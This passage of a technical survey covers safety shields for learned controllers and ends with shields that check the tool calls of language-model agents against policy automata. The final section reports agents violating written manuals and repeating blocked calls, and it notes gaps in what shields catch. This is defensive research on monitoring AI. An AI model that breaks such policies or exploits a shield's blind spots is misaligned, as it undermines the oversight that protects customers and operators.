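Suppose a robot's controller proposes driving straight on, but there is a crate ahead. The shield would allow a turn of at least 30 degrees to the left or at least 40 degrees to the right, and the robot's destination is on the right. The effect on return could look like this if the shield intervenes in 5 percent of steps and γ is 0.99:

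| Executed command | Disadvantage | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop (fallback) | 3 | 15 |
| 30 degrees left (projection) | 0.8 | 4 |
| 40 degrees right (the controller's own choice among allowed commands) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In reality the intervention rate would change too.

Restriction does best in this example because the controller has information about the destination that the shield lacks. But restriction requires a controller that can rank the alternatives, and many trained controllers output only a single command. Even when a controller can rank them, its ranking may be misleading if it assumes that no shield will intervene later.

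Jun and Joa's parking experiments show that a filter's performance can depend heavily on what it keeps the executed command close to. Their controller combines four learned policies, one for each parking space, and outputs four candidate paths with weights. One filter they tested stays close to the path with the highest weight. In 50 scenarios, a wall blocked the spaces that the controller favoured at first. With a two-second planning horizon, this filter prevented every collision, but the car stopped near the wall and never parked. Jun and Joa's own filter looks for a safe path that is likely under all four candidates together. It also prevented every collision and reached a parking space in all 50 scenarios. Its average return was 366, compared with 213 for the other filter.

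In another 50 scenarios without the wall, the simpler filter parked the car every time and had the higher return, 382 against 360. Jun and Joa's filter failed once. But when the filters planned only one second ahead, the simpler one never parked the car, while Jun and Joa's always did. So considering all the candidates can help even when the favourite is possible. Jun and Joa do not guarantee that their filter will always find a safe path at the next step.

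*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* avoids the abrupt change from one command to another by blending them:

executed command = (1 − λ) × proposed command + λ × fallback command

The fallback's weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. If the controller proposes an acceleration of 2 and the fallback proposes −2, then λ = 0.25 gives an acceleration of 1. Such a shield changes many commands slightly, so its intervention rate may be high even when it reduces performance very little. But a blend of two safe commands is not always safe. Turning left and turning right may both avoid the crate, but their average leads straight into it.

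### Putting a price on interference

A designer can also include the cost of interventions in the calculation that produces the shield. A method from 2019 does this with a game between the shield and the learned controller. In each round, the controller proposes a command, the shield keeps or changes it, and chance determines the plant's next state. One score measures how badly the plant is behaving, and another charges the shield for each change. The shield minimises the long-run average of

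w × interference + (1 − w) × behaviour

where w lies between 0 and 1, while the game assumes that the controller tries to make this average as high as possible.

The standard example is a traffic light. The shield counts the cars waiting in each direction, up to a maximum, and the behaviour score is the difference between the north–south and east–west totals. Changing the controller's command has a cost of 1. This cost is weighted by w, and the behaviour score by 1 − w. Suppose a change would reduce the difference by two cars in each of the next three steps, or 6 in total. With w = 0.5, the weighted cost is 0.5 and the weighted reduction is 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the shield changes the command. With w = 0.9, the weighted cost is 0.9 and the weighted reduction is only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so the shield keeps the controller's command.

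In simulations with a learned controller, a low w made the shield intervene often, and traffic got worse because the shield's rule was much cruder than the controller's. At w = 0.4, cars waited less than without a shield, even in the kind of traffic the controller had trained for. In another simulation, a controller got stuck showing red to the main road, and a shield got traffic moving again by changing only 20 commands.

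Unlike with the safety shields in earlier sections, no single intervention by these shields is necessary to prevent a violation, so minimal interference does not apply. The shields are also optimal for average cost in the model, and real traffic may behave differently.

Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, address the second problem by updating the model while the traffic light operates. Their shield estimates the probability of each change in the queues, gives recent observations more weight, and recomputes its strategy every 500 seconds. They also replace the hostile controller in the game with probabilities for what the controller will propose. For queues of up to nine cars, this reduced the time to compute a shield from 632 seconds to 0.158 seconds. The shield performed similarly in their comparison, but it no longer protects against the worst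 possible controller.

In one simulation, Pranger and colleagues used a controller that switched the traffic light every 20 seconds. After 500 seconds, 65 percent of cars began to arrive on one road. Congestion built up without a shield, while the shields reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude. Shields with a higher penalty for interfering began intervening later, because their model first had to be updated to reflect the longer queues. Eventually all the shields intervened equally often and performed equally well.

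The benefits depend on whose waiting time the designer counts. When Pranger and colleagues used a shield to give buses priority, buses waited less and other traffic waited longer. These interventions would count as a loss in a return that covers all vehicles, even though they did what the designer wanted.

### Acting before an emergency stop

An intervention can be disruptive because it comes late. In the system that Thumm and colleagues study, each command from the learned controller lasts for several short time steps. At each step, the shield checks that the robot could still stop without entering any space that a person or obstacle might reach by then. A command can pass the first few checks and fail a later one, so the robot has to brake in the middle of a movement.

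Thumm and colleagues add a check before the movement begins. It simulates the entire command followed by a stop. If a collision is possible, the system looks for another command in one of two ways:

- *Proactive replacement* draws random commands and executes the first one that passes the check.
- *Proactive projection* looks for the furthest point that the robot can safely reach on the straight line towards its intended position.

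If neither finds anything, the robot executes a neutral command, such as staying still. The original shield always remains active, so safety does not depend on the new check.

The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach target positions near a moving person. With the shield alone, the trained controller triggered an emergency manoeuvre in 2.5 percent of its steps. Adding either proactive replacement or projection reduced this to about 0.25 percent. Performance fell slightly with projection but not with replacement. In simulated navigation tasks, replacement was less effective because random draws often failed to produce a safe command. Projection worked in all of these tasks but slightly reduced the controller's return.

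The drop from 2.5 to 0.25 percent covers only emergency manoeuvres. It leaves out the commands that the new check changes, so the acceptance rate may have fallen. If an emergency stop has a disadvantage of 1, an early correction has a disadvantage of 0.05, and γ = 0.99, then emergency stops in 2.5 percent of steps cause a loss of 2.5. If early corrections in 5 percent of steps reduce the stops to 0.25 percent, the loss falls by 80 percent to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, even though the share of changed commands more than doubles.

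### Learning what an intervention will lead to

A shield that always projects onto the nearest allowed command minimises each correction but not their sum, because a slightly larger correction now may avoid a series of large ones later. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) measure the *intervention effort* of a step as the squared distance between the executed command and the one the original controller proposed. They train a neural network whose output W(x) estimates the lowest total effort that the filter will still need from state x onwards.

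For each command u, the filter computes

residual = W(next state) − W(x) + effort of u

If W is exact, the residual is zero for the best command and positive for every worse one. The filter selects a command that is close to the proposed one and has a small residual, but only from the commands that a barrier function allows. Because this restriction is never relaxed, a poor estimate of W can make interventions reduce performance more but cannot make the plant unsafe, provided that the model is right and an allowed command always exists.

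Autenrieb and colleagues tested the new filter on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around two spherical obstacles. In one run, the proposed command was allowed at the start, so the conventional filter executed it with no effort. But the command had a residual of 2.04, meaning it would raise the expected future effort by that amount. The new filter instead used 0.72 of effort immediately and lowered the expected future effort by 0.70. By the end of the run, it had used a total effort of 93.6, compared with 218.0 for the conventional filter. The best solution the researchers found offline used 74.4.

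They then compared the filters from 100 starting states that they had not used for training or tuning. All runs were safe and reached the goal.

| Filter | Mean total effort | Mean computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest allowed command | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| With learned future cost | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The learned estimate cut the mean effort by 49.5 percent and lowered the effort for all 100 starting states. Two more networks, trained from different random initialisations, reduced the mean by 50.6 and 49.2 percent. Planning ahead reduced effort further but took over seven times as long to compute.

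After a run, an engineer can check the result without knowing how accurate W is. When the residuals are added up, the intermediate values of W cancel, as in the performance difference lemma, leaving an upper bound on the total effort. In the run described above, this bound was 100.67, below the 218.0 of the conventional filter.

Effort is based on the squared size of corrections, so it differs from lost return and the number of interventions. One correction of size 4 has an effort of 16, while four corrections of size 1 have a combined effort of 4. A filter can therefore halve the effort and still change more commands. This filter deliberately changes some allowed commands, so it does not have the property of minimal interference. The tests used a simple hand-designed original controller and kept the obstacles in the same places during training and testing, so a different controller or a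 new arrangement of obstacles would require new estimates.

### Fewer crashes but more timeouts

A single return figure may not show that a shield has changed how a controller fails. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) tested a learned drone controller with and without a shield on the same 180 simulated forest missions. The shield keeps a 15-second record of where the drone's depth camera has detected obstacles, limits movement in directions the camera cannot see, and backs the drone up along its flight path if it gets too close to an obstacle.

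| Outcome | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crash | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 2.8% | 23.3% |

With the shield, 90 fewer missions ended in a crash, 56 more succeeded and 37 more timed out. The shield was clearly worth having, but roughly four in ten of the avoided crashes became timeouts. Whether a timeout is much better than a crash depends on the mission. A late parcel is better than a broken drone, but a search for an injured person may fail either way.

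The shield has no formal guarantee, and its own commands can cause crashes. In a pilot test of its first version, 10 of 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone. Most of the collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the camera, which covers only 73 degrees. The memory of earlier images addresses this problem. Five other versions of the controller improved by similar amounts with the revised shield, which suggests the gain does not depend on one network. All the shielded drones flew slowly, at average speeds between 1.16 and 1.36 metres per second.

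### The cost of checking commands

A shield uses computing time at every step, even when it accepts the command. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* compares this recurring computing time with the time needed to change the controller once. Its method starts from a *barrier certificate*, a function that proves the plant will never enter an unsafe region under a given network. When a new obstacle appears, the proof no longer covers the area around it, so the method repairs the certificate only in that area and changes the network there if necessary.

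In one benchmark with three new obstacles, the repairs took 95.7 seconds. A shield's checks and interventions took 573.2 seconds over 200 runs, or about 2.9 seconds per run, so the repairs save time from the 34th run. They also gave a slightly higher average reward than the shield (54.6 instead of 51.3), and all runs succeeded, compared with 97 percent with the shield.

The advantage varies widely between plants. In a second benchmark, the repairs took 115.4 seconds and the shield took 158.6, so repair needed 146 runs to save time overall. For a simulated pendulum, repairing the certificate for the first obstacle took 932.3 seconds, although later obstacles took less than 90 seconds each. The plant has to stop or use other protection during the repair. The paper recommends shields for obstacles that soon disappear and repair for those that remain. Repair also requires access to the network,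 whereas a shield can treat it as a black box.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the shield but call it less often. They trained controllers to move through a simple two-dimensional world without hitting obstacles. The five best had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verification tool found situations in which each of them would choose an unsafe command. Adding a shield made them safe. It overrode only 5.3 to 11.0 percent of their commands, but it had to check every command, including those it accepted, and this made the runs take 31 to 40 times as long.

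The researchers therefore find out in advance where a check is unnecessary:

1. A sampling method divides all possible sensor readings into regions that appear safe and regions that may not be.
2. A verification tool tries to prove that the network always chooses a safe command in the regions that appear safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering step merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones. This may include some safe readings, which costs time but not safety.
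4. At run time, the system calls the shield only when the current reading lies in one of the merged regions.

The shield was then active in 29 to 45 percent of steps, and the runs took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield, which is a large improvement but still slow. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network on a computing cluster.

In a second test, a robot navigated with distance sensors. Calling the shield at every step made the runs 4.4 to 4.8 times as long, and the new method reduced this to 1.5–3.6 times. But the researchers skipped formal verification to save time and relied on the sampling method, which gives only probabilistic estimates, so some regions without a shield might contain unsafe commands.

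The method also loses one of the main advantages of shields, that they stay valid when developers retrain the network. The proof that a region needs no shield applies to only one network, so after every retraining developers must repeat the verification or go back to checking every command.

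## Training a controller together with its shield

A controller trained without a shield has never encountered an intervention, so it may repeatedly propose the same forbidden command and cannot plan around the replacements. Many developers therefore train the controller with the shield in place, which also protects the plant while it tries out commands. How this affects interventions and performance depends partly on what the learning algorithm records when the shield changes a command.

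### What the learner records after a correction

Reinforcement learning works from records of a state, a command, the reward and the next state. After a correction, there are two commands that could go into the record. Suppose the car from the earlier examples is 4 metres from the wall at speed 2 and earns a reward of 1 per metre. The controller proposes +1, and the shield executes 0, so the car moves 2 metres. The designer has four options:

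| Option | What the learner finds out |
|---|---|
| Record the proposal (+1) with reward 2 | +1 is exactly as good as 0 here |
| Record the executed command (0) with reward 2 | 0 earns 2; nothing about +1 |
| Record the proposal with a penalty, such as −10 | +1 is a bad choice here |
| Hide +1 from the controller beforehand | Nothing about +1, which it can't choose |

The learning algorithm limits which command can be recorded for training, the one the controller proposed or the one executed after filtering. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that *on-policy* algorithms need the proposed command because they update a controller only from commands it has just drawn itself. The learner then in effect trains in a safe environment that includes the filter. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from other commands, so they can record the executed command and treat the filter as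 an expert to imitate. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, correcting commands may bias what the controller learns.

Training can go badly wrong when the learning algorithm records only the executed command. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, trained controllers for an inverted pendulum with two learning algorithms, for a million steps each. In one version, the algorithm learned from the fallback's command whenever the fallback replaced a proposal. In the other, it recorded the rejected proposal with a penalty, and the fallback then safely ended the training run.

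Phan and colleagues tested each controller from 1,000 starting states and stopped a run as soon as the controller proposed a command that the fallback might not be able to recover from. The controllers trained on replacements proposed such a command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained with penalties never did, and completed all 500 steps of every run. The difference is probably because the first group had no record of what was wrong with the rejected commands. However, the two versions also differed in whether a training run continued after a rejection, and the researchers did not test recording the proposed command with the reward that followed.

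### Faster learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested several of these options in their early experiments. In one, a robot on a grid of 15 by 9 cells had to visit two regions in order without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. The learner submitted either one command or a ranking of three. A ranking lets the learner update its estimates for up to four commands after one correction. The learner that ranked three commands and received no penalties for corrections found the best path, while the others settled on worse ones.

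On a smaller grid, a shielded learner reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded learner with a large penalty for unsafe commands never did. In the water tank, learners with and without a shield both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Alshiekh and colleagues also argue that a shield preserves convergence guarantees, because the plant and the shield together form another Markov decision process. The guarantees hold only if the learner can observe the shield's state and the rule for replacing commands stays the same during training.

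In newer grid-world experiments, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses a mask to hide forbidden commands from the agent. In the first experiment, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10 percent chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. One shield forbids commands with a risk above 1 percent, and the other forbids those with a risk above 0.1 percent. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

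In the second experiment, an adversary patrols the grid, and the shield forbids every command that could let the adversary catch the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The agent without a shield never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low. These results are averages over five training runs. A shield therefore does not always hamper exploration, at least on small grids with an exact model, where it mostly removes attempts that would have ended the episode early.

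Comparisons of this kind are easy to distort. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, reran published studies with the original code and found that some had given the safe methods easier starting states or more careful tuning. Others had made the unprotected learner continue after a crash, so it also had to learn how to act in a situation a real vehicle would not face. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the improvements claimed for the safe methods disappeared.

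Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds per configuration. On-policy algorithms benefited more from a filter during training than off-policy ones. Agents learned best with filters that switch to a backup controller at the edge of a safe set computed in advance. They also conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it.

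### Dependence and side effects

*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) shows how large this dependence can be in a driving experiment. The paper describes a filter that corrects a car's steering, but not its speed, to keep the car at least 4 metres from a stationary pedestrian. Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues trained one controller with the filter and one without it on a simulated curved road with pedestrians as obstacles, then tested both with and without the filter in 200 runs each.

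| Filter in training | Filter in the test | Runs that hit an obstacle | Average share of the track completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 8.5% | 94.8% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Yes | No | 44% | 62.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 0% | 100% |

With the filter active, the two controllers look equally good. Without it, the controller that trained with the filter hits an obstacle about five times as often as the other. It collided only three times during training, so it had very few examples of what happens when a car steers towards a pedestrian. When the researchers moved the obstacles slightly, the collision rates without the filter rose to 60 percent for this controller and 34 percent for the other.

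The filter still helped during training. The controller trained with it collected 28 percent more reward than the one trained without it, mainly because fewer episodes ended early in a collision. But it also hit the curb more often. Over training, the rate of curb hits fell from 100 percent to 8 percent without the filter, but only to 30 percent with it. The filter turns the car away from obstacles and therefore towards the side of the road, which its specification does not cover. Ferlez and colleagues report this side effect in testing as well, but a curb hit would have kept the car from completing the track, and both controllers completed it in all 200 test runs with the filter.

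A developer who evaluates a controller only with its shield would miss the controller's dependence on it, so Hamilton and colleagues ran every evaluation both with and without the shield.

### Why a shield need not lower the best performance

Dependence is a separate problem from poor performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a controller trained with a filter and deployed with the same filter can reach the best return that any safe controller attains. Their theorem applies to specifications that tolerate no violations, and has these assumptions:

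- **The filter is perfect.** It is as permissive as the shield that the game algorithm computes, and it changes only commands outside the allowed set.
- **Every training run starts in the safe set.**
- **Nothing changes over time.** The plant, the reward and the filter stay the same, and rewards are bounded.
- **The learning algorithm converges** on ordinary Markov decision processes, and its conditions for doing so, such as sufficient exploration, also hold with the filter.

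The proof compares two equations. Let φ(s, a) be the command that the filter executes when the controller proposes a in state s. With the filter in place, the best achievable return V satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(next state after φ(s, a))] }

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and E takes the average over possible next states. For controllers that have no filter but must always choose safe commands, the equation is

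V(s) = max over all allowed commands u of { r(s, u) + γ · E[V(next state after u)] }

The maximum in the first equation is taken over more proposals, but its value depends only on the executed commands. A perfect filter executes only allowed commands, and it executes any allowed command the controller proposes. Both maxima are therefore over the same executed commands, and the equations are identical. Since γ is below 1, they have only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal. The controller and filter together act as a single safe controller, which gets the same return in deployment as the learner got in training. If training ends within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, the deployed pair is within ε of the best safe controller's return.

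Suppose the car is 4 metres from the wall at speed 2, and the best future return is 3 after braking and 5 after holding speed. The shield replaces acceleration with holding speed, so proposing to accelerate is also worth 5. The best return is therefore 5, the same as for a controller that can choose only between the two safe commands, braking and holding speed.

The guarantee depends on how permissive the shield is. A shield that accounts for possible ice would permit only braking here, which limits the return from this state to 3 even if the road is always dry. For this stricter shield, the proof shows only that training can reach the best return among controllers that stay within its allowed sets. The theorem also covers only the end result of training, not how long training takes.

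Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings. Nobody can compute the exact safe set for this system, so they trained an approximate filter by reinforcement learning. One version relied on the filter's estimate of whether a state was safe, and had some violations. The other used a recovery check of up to 100 steps, and had none in five training runs on each of two tasks. Learners with either version achieved final returns at least as high as those without a filter. On a task that rewards driving fast around a circle near a wall, the learner with the recovery check also learned faster and reached a higher return. A filter cannot raise the best return a safe controller can reach, so this gain must come from easier learning.

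### Adapting to a learned filter

In 2026 two groups tested what happens when a controller does not train with the filter it later uses. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train the filter as a neural network alongside the controller. A second network estimates the worst harm that will follow a command if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter learns to minimise

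‖executed − proposed‖² + λ · max(0, estimated harm + margin)

where positive harm means a violation, and a large λ gives safety priority over small corrections. The controller trains on the task reward alone, without any penalty for violations or interventions.

One test uses a point that moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, although the reward is highest 2 units away. A controller that ignores the filter therefore has an incentive to keep pushing against the limit. Because the optimal safe controller is known for this task, the test checks the theorem directly. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

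| Controller and filter | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal safe controller | −219.4 | 100% |
| Trained with an exact filter | −219.4 | 100% |
| Trained with the learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Learned filter, but controller not trained through it | −230.5 | 97.5% |
| Trained with a cautious filter from a simplified model | −241.4 | 99.95% |

As the theorem predicts, training with an exact filter barely reduces the controller's performance. Training with the overly cautious filter reduces it more than leaving the filter out of training does.

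When the controller did not train through the filter, the return on the circle task fell from 19.20 to 8.96 and the share of safe runs from 100 to 98.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a controller proposes more unsafe commands, which fill the training data and make it harder to learn a good filter. A new controller trained with a finished filter did about as well as the original pair, with a return of 18.46. These figures are averages over only three training runs.

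The method also worked on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. It was safe in 99.95 percent of runs, compared with 80.37 percent without a filter, and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered return. When the robot was pushed at the start, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 21.5 to 85.5 percent but reduced the return by about a third, because the robot sometimes let itself fall to stay out of the protected area. Since both the filter and the harm estimate are learned, the method has no formal safety guarantee.

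In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied four-legged robots that play a touchdown game. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail, then trained the players with the filter in place. They also trained players with four other methods, two of which are shown in the table, and tested each method with and without the same filter. In the race, each robot tries to reach the other's line first. In the second game, one robot attacks and the other defends.

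| Training method | Race: wins | Race: safe | Attack–defence: wins | Attack–defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Ending episodes at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, filter added afterwards | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| The same, filter added afterwards | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

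In the race, adding the filter afterwards made all four methods safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the attack–defence game, it lowered the win rate of three methods, in one case by 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these players repeatedly propose unsafe commands in some states, so the filter keeps interrupting them. The safety rates and win rates fit this explanation but do not measure how often the filter intervened.

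The researchers also had a real robot play against a person, ten times in each role. The robot trained with the filter reached the line in 70 percent of its attacks and was safe in 80 percent, compared with 50 and 60 percent for the best alternative. The alternatives played without a filter in these trials, so the results do not separate the effect of training with a filter from the effect of using one during the game.

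### Retraining on rejected commands

Training can also continue after deployment, using the rejected commands. In the Neural Simplex architecture of Phan and colleagues, the fallback takes over when the network proposes a command that could make recovery impossible. The network continues to propose commands while the fallback controls the plant. The system simulates one step for each proposal and records the result, with a large penalty if the proposal would have triggered the fallback. The network never trains on the fallback's commands, because imitating a cautious controller could reduce performance. The network regains control when the plant is far enough from danger or a simulation predicts no rejection in the near future.

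This was tested on a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for about 71,000 steps. Each of those steps produced one update of the network. The network was then tested at several stages from the same 1,000 starting states, with each run ending at the first rejected command.

| Updates | Runs with a rejected command | Runs that reached the target |
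|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

Interventions became much rarer, and performance improved. These 71,000 updates, made only when the controller had just made a serious mistake, helped more than continuing the original training for 3 million steps. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the figures do not show how well the improvement carries over to new surroundings.

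In a second test, the network controlled insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, and the fallback switched the pump off. The network proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward. Phan and colleagues had deliberately stopped the original training early, so the network had a lot of room to improve.

### What happens to the acceptance rate

Training with a shield does not necessarily raise the acceptance rate. If the algorithm records proposals with the rewards that follow and adds no penalty for interventions, it discourages only interventions that reduce reward. For example, the car held at the wall stays where it is and receives no reward whether its controller proposes to accelerate or to stand still. After 100 steps, two controllers with the same return could have acceptance rates of 3 percent and close to 100 percent, and both could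 be optimal under the theorem of Oh and colleagues.

Penalising each intervention trains the learner to propose commands that the filter accepts. If the filter is perfect, the penalty need not reduce the return, because the controller can propose every replacement itself and never trigger the filter. During training, however, most algorithms vary their commands at random. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step at its speed limit and 0.9 slightly below it. If it aims for the limit, random variation puts half its proposals over the limit, and a penalty of 0.5 for each reduces its average reward to about 0.75 per step. The robot therefore learns to aim for the lower speed, and may continue to do so after the random variation ends. This may partly explain why penalised learners found worse paths in the grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues.

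If the shield corrects commands instead of hiding them, a developer can follow progress by recording interventions together with the return.

### Removing or changing the shield

The theorem guarantees the performance of the controller and filter together. If a developer removes the filter, behaviour that was harmless with it can become dangerous, as the ShieldNN tests showed. Alshiekh and colleagues state that their shield must stay active after training, whether or not the learner was penalised. Penalties train the controller to avoid unsafe commands but do not guarantee that it always will. The penalised pendulum controllers proposed no unrecoverable commands in 1,000 test runs, which is encouraging but covers only one simple plant.

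Replacing the shield with a different one keeps the plant safe if the new shield is sound, but performance may suffer. A stricter shield rejects commands that the controller has learned to rely on, as happened to the touchdown players that received a filter only after training. A more permissive shield can also hurt performance. Suppose a robot has learned to command full speed in a corridor because its shield always reduces the speed to 1 metre per second. If better brakes allow the shield to permit 2 metres per second, the robot drives twice as fast and may miss its turn, although it hits nothing. Shields that adapt during operation, or that an engineer updates when the brakes wear out, violate the theorem's assumption that the filter stays the same.

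The experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer can keep a filter and train a new controller with it. They did not test adding a new filter to a finished controller, so it is safer to train the controller further with the new filter. This may not take long, although the evidence comes from a change of track rather than a change of filter. When Ferlez and colleagues moved their two controllers to a new track, 500 more training episodes were enough for both to complete at least 97 percent of it without hitting an obstacle while the filter was active.

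## Shields for language-model agents that use tools

A language model becomes an *agent* when software lets it act through *tool calls*, such as calls that look up an order or pay a refund. Each call names a tool and supplies its arguments, for example a customer and an amount. The tool returns a result, and the model chooses its next call. Companies often have written manuals for this kind of work, but an agent does not always follow the manual, even when the manual is in its prompt.

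A shield can sit between an agent and its tools, as it does between a controller and a plant. The proposed call is the command, the record of past calls and results is the state, and the manual, translated into temporal logic, is the specification. Call results are the disturbance because the agent does not choose them.

### A refund rule as an automaton

Suppose an agent must not refund a customer before it has checked that customer's identity. In the notation that Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use for rules of this kind, it reads

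¬refund(c) W checked(c)

W stands for "weak until". The formula forbids refunds to customer c until an identity check on c succeeds, and forbids them altogether if none ever succeeds.

The automaton for this rule has three states: "unchecked", "checked" and "error". It starts in "unchecked", and a successful identity check moves it to "checked", where it stays. A refund in "unchecked" would lead to "error", so the shield rejects the refund. All other calls leave the state unchanged.

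| Proposed call | State before the call | Shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up Ana's order | unchecked | allows | order found |
| Refund Ana | unchecked | rejects | – |
| Check Ana's identity | unchecked | allows | check fails |
| Refund Ana | unchecked | rejects | – |
| Check Ana's identity | unchecked | allows | check succeeds |
| Refund Ana | checked | allows | refund paid |
| Refund Ben | unchecked | rejects | – |

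The shield runs a separate copy of the automaton for each customer, because otherwise Ana's identity check would also permit Ben's refund. A filter that checks each call separately could not enforce the rule, since all three proposals to refund Ana are identical. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) combines such automata with counters, so its rules can also limit the number of transfers or the size of a refund.

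### What a check of the past cannot foresee

The refund automaton needs no model of the environment because the agent can always obey the rule by doing nothing, unlike a car heading for a wall, which must brake or steer to avoid a crash.

When a policy contains obligations as well as prohibitions, a shield that checks only the past can allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the agent must email a confirmation of every refund before the session ends, and must never email a customer who has withdrawn consent. Ana has withdrawn consent, and the agent proposes to refund her. The shield allows the refund because it breaks neither rule by itself. The agent must then either email Ana or end the session without a confirmation, and both break a rule.

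A shield can find such dead ends by computing a game from the rules, in which the results of calls are the environment's moves. MENTOR, a shield by Anand and colleagues, does this and blocks a call if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, checks each rule separately at run time. It tests in advance whether all the rules can hold together, but Ana's case would pass this test because the two rules conflict only after certain refunds.

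Neither system has a model of what the tools will do. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight to book a later one, which turns out to be full. If the manual permits cancellations, the shield allows the cancellation, and the customer is left without a flight. To prevent this, the shield would need a model of the airline's bookings from which to compute a safe set.

### Which policies a shield can enforce

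*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies shields that must decide before an irreversible call takes effect. It proves that such a shield can enforce a policy without ever altering a compliant sequence of calls if and only if the policy is a safety specification and the shield can recognise which histories still have an acceptable continuation.

A shield cannot enforce the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" because it is a liveness property. A system that could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived could enforce it, but a shield has to decide on the payment before the confirmation arrives. Letting the shield substitute other calls does not allow it to enforce any additional policies.

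The end of the session can serve as a deadline for such an obligation. MENTOR treats "done" as a tool call and blocks it while an obligation is outstanding, but it cannot make the agent fulfil the obligation. In one benchmark, MENTOR stopped blocking "done" after 25 calls, so a session could end with an obligation unfulfilled.

Even when a policy is enforceable, it can be hard to tell in advance whether its rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. An algorithm does exist when counters only go up and each rule compares them with fixed numbers. Rules of this kind can still cap spending for each recipient and stop an agent from sending anything after the user revokes access.

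### Blocking calls in customer service

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 tasks in seven areas of customer service, including banking and hotels. The policy permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
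| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent prevented nearly all the violations and barely reduced success on permitted tasks. The reduction came entirely from healthcare, where the agent could have retried after a rejection but did not. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent of forbidden tasks, while a policy in the prompt blocked only 45 percent.

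To measure wrong rejections, the researchers replayed recorded runs from 23 models. ContrAgent blocked less than 1 percent of the compliant runs for 19 of the models, and at most 4.5 percent for any model. It also missed about a quarter of the violating runs, mainly because no rule covered what the agent had done. It caught only 55 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 95 violating runs, so the 98 percent from the live test may not carry over to other tasks.

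### Giving advice along with a rejection

An agent may repeat a call after a shield blocks it. Anand and colleagues observed this with AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based shield. In a task where the manual allowed only an economy ticket, AgentSpec blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. MENTOR returns the violated rule together with a permitted call, here the same booking in economy. If the developer has access to the model's output probabilities, MENTOR can also stop the model from generating forbidden calls and make useful calls more likely, a technique it adapts from *Follow the STARs*.

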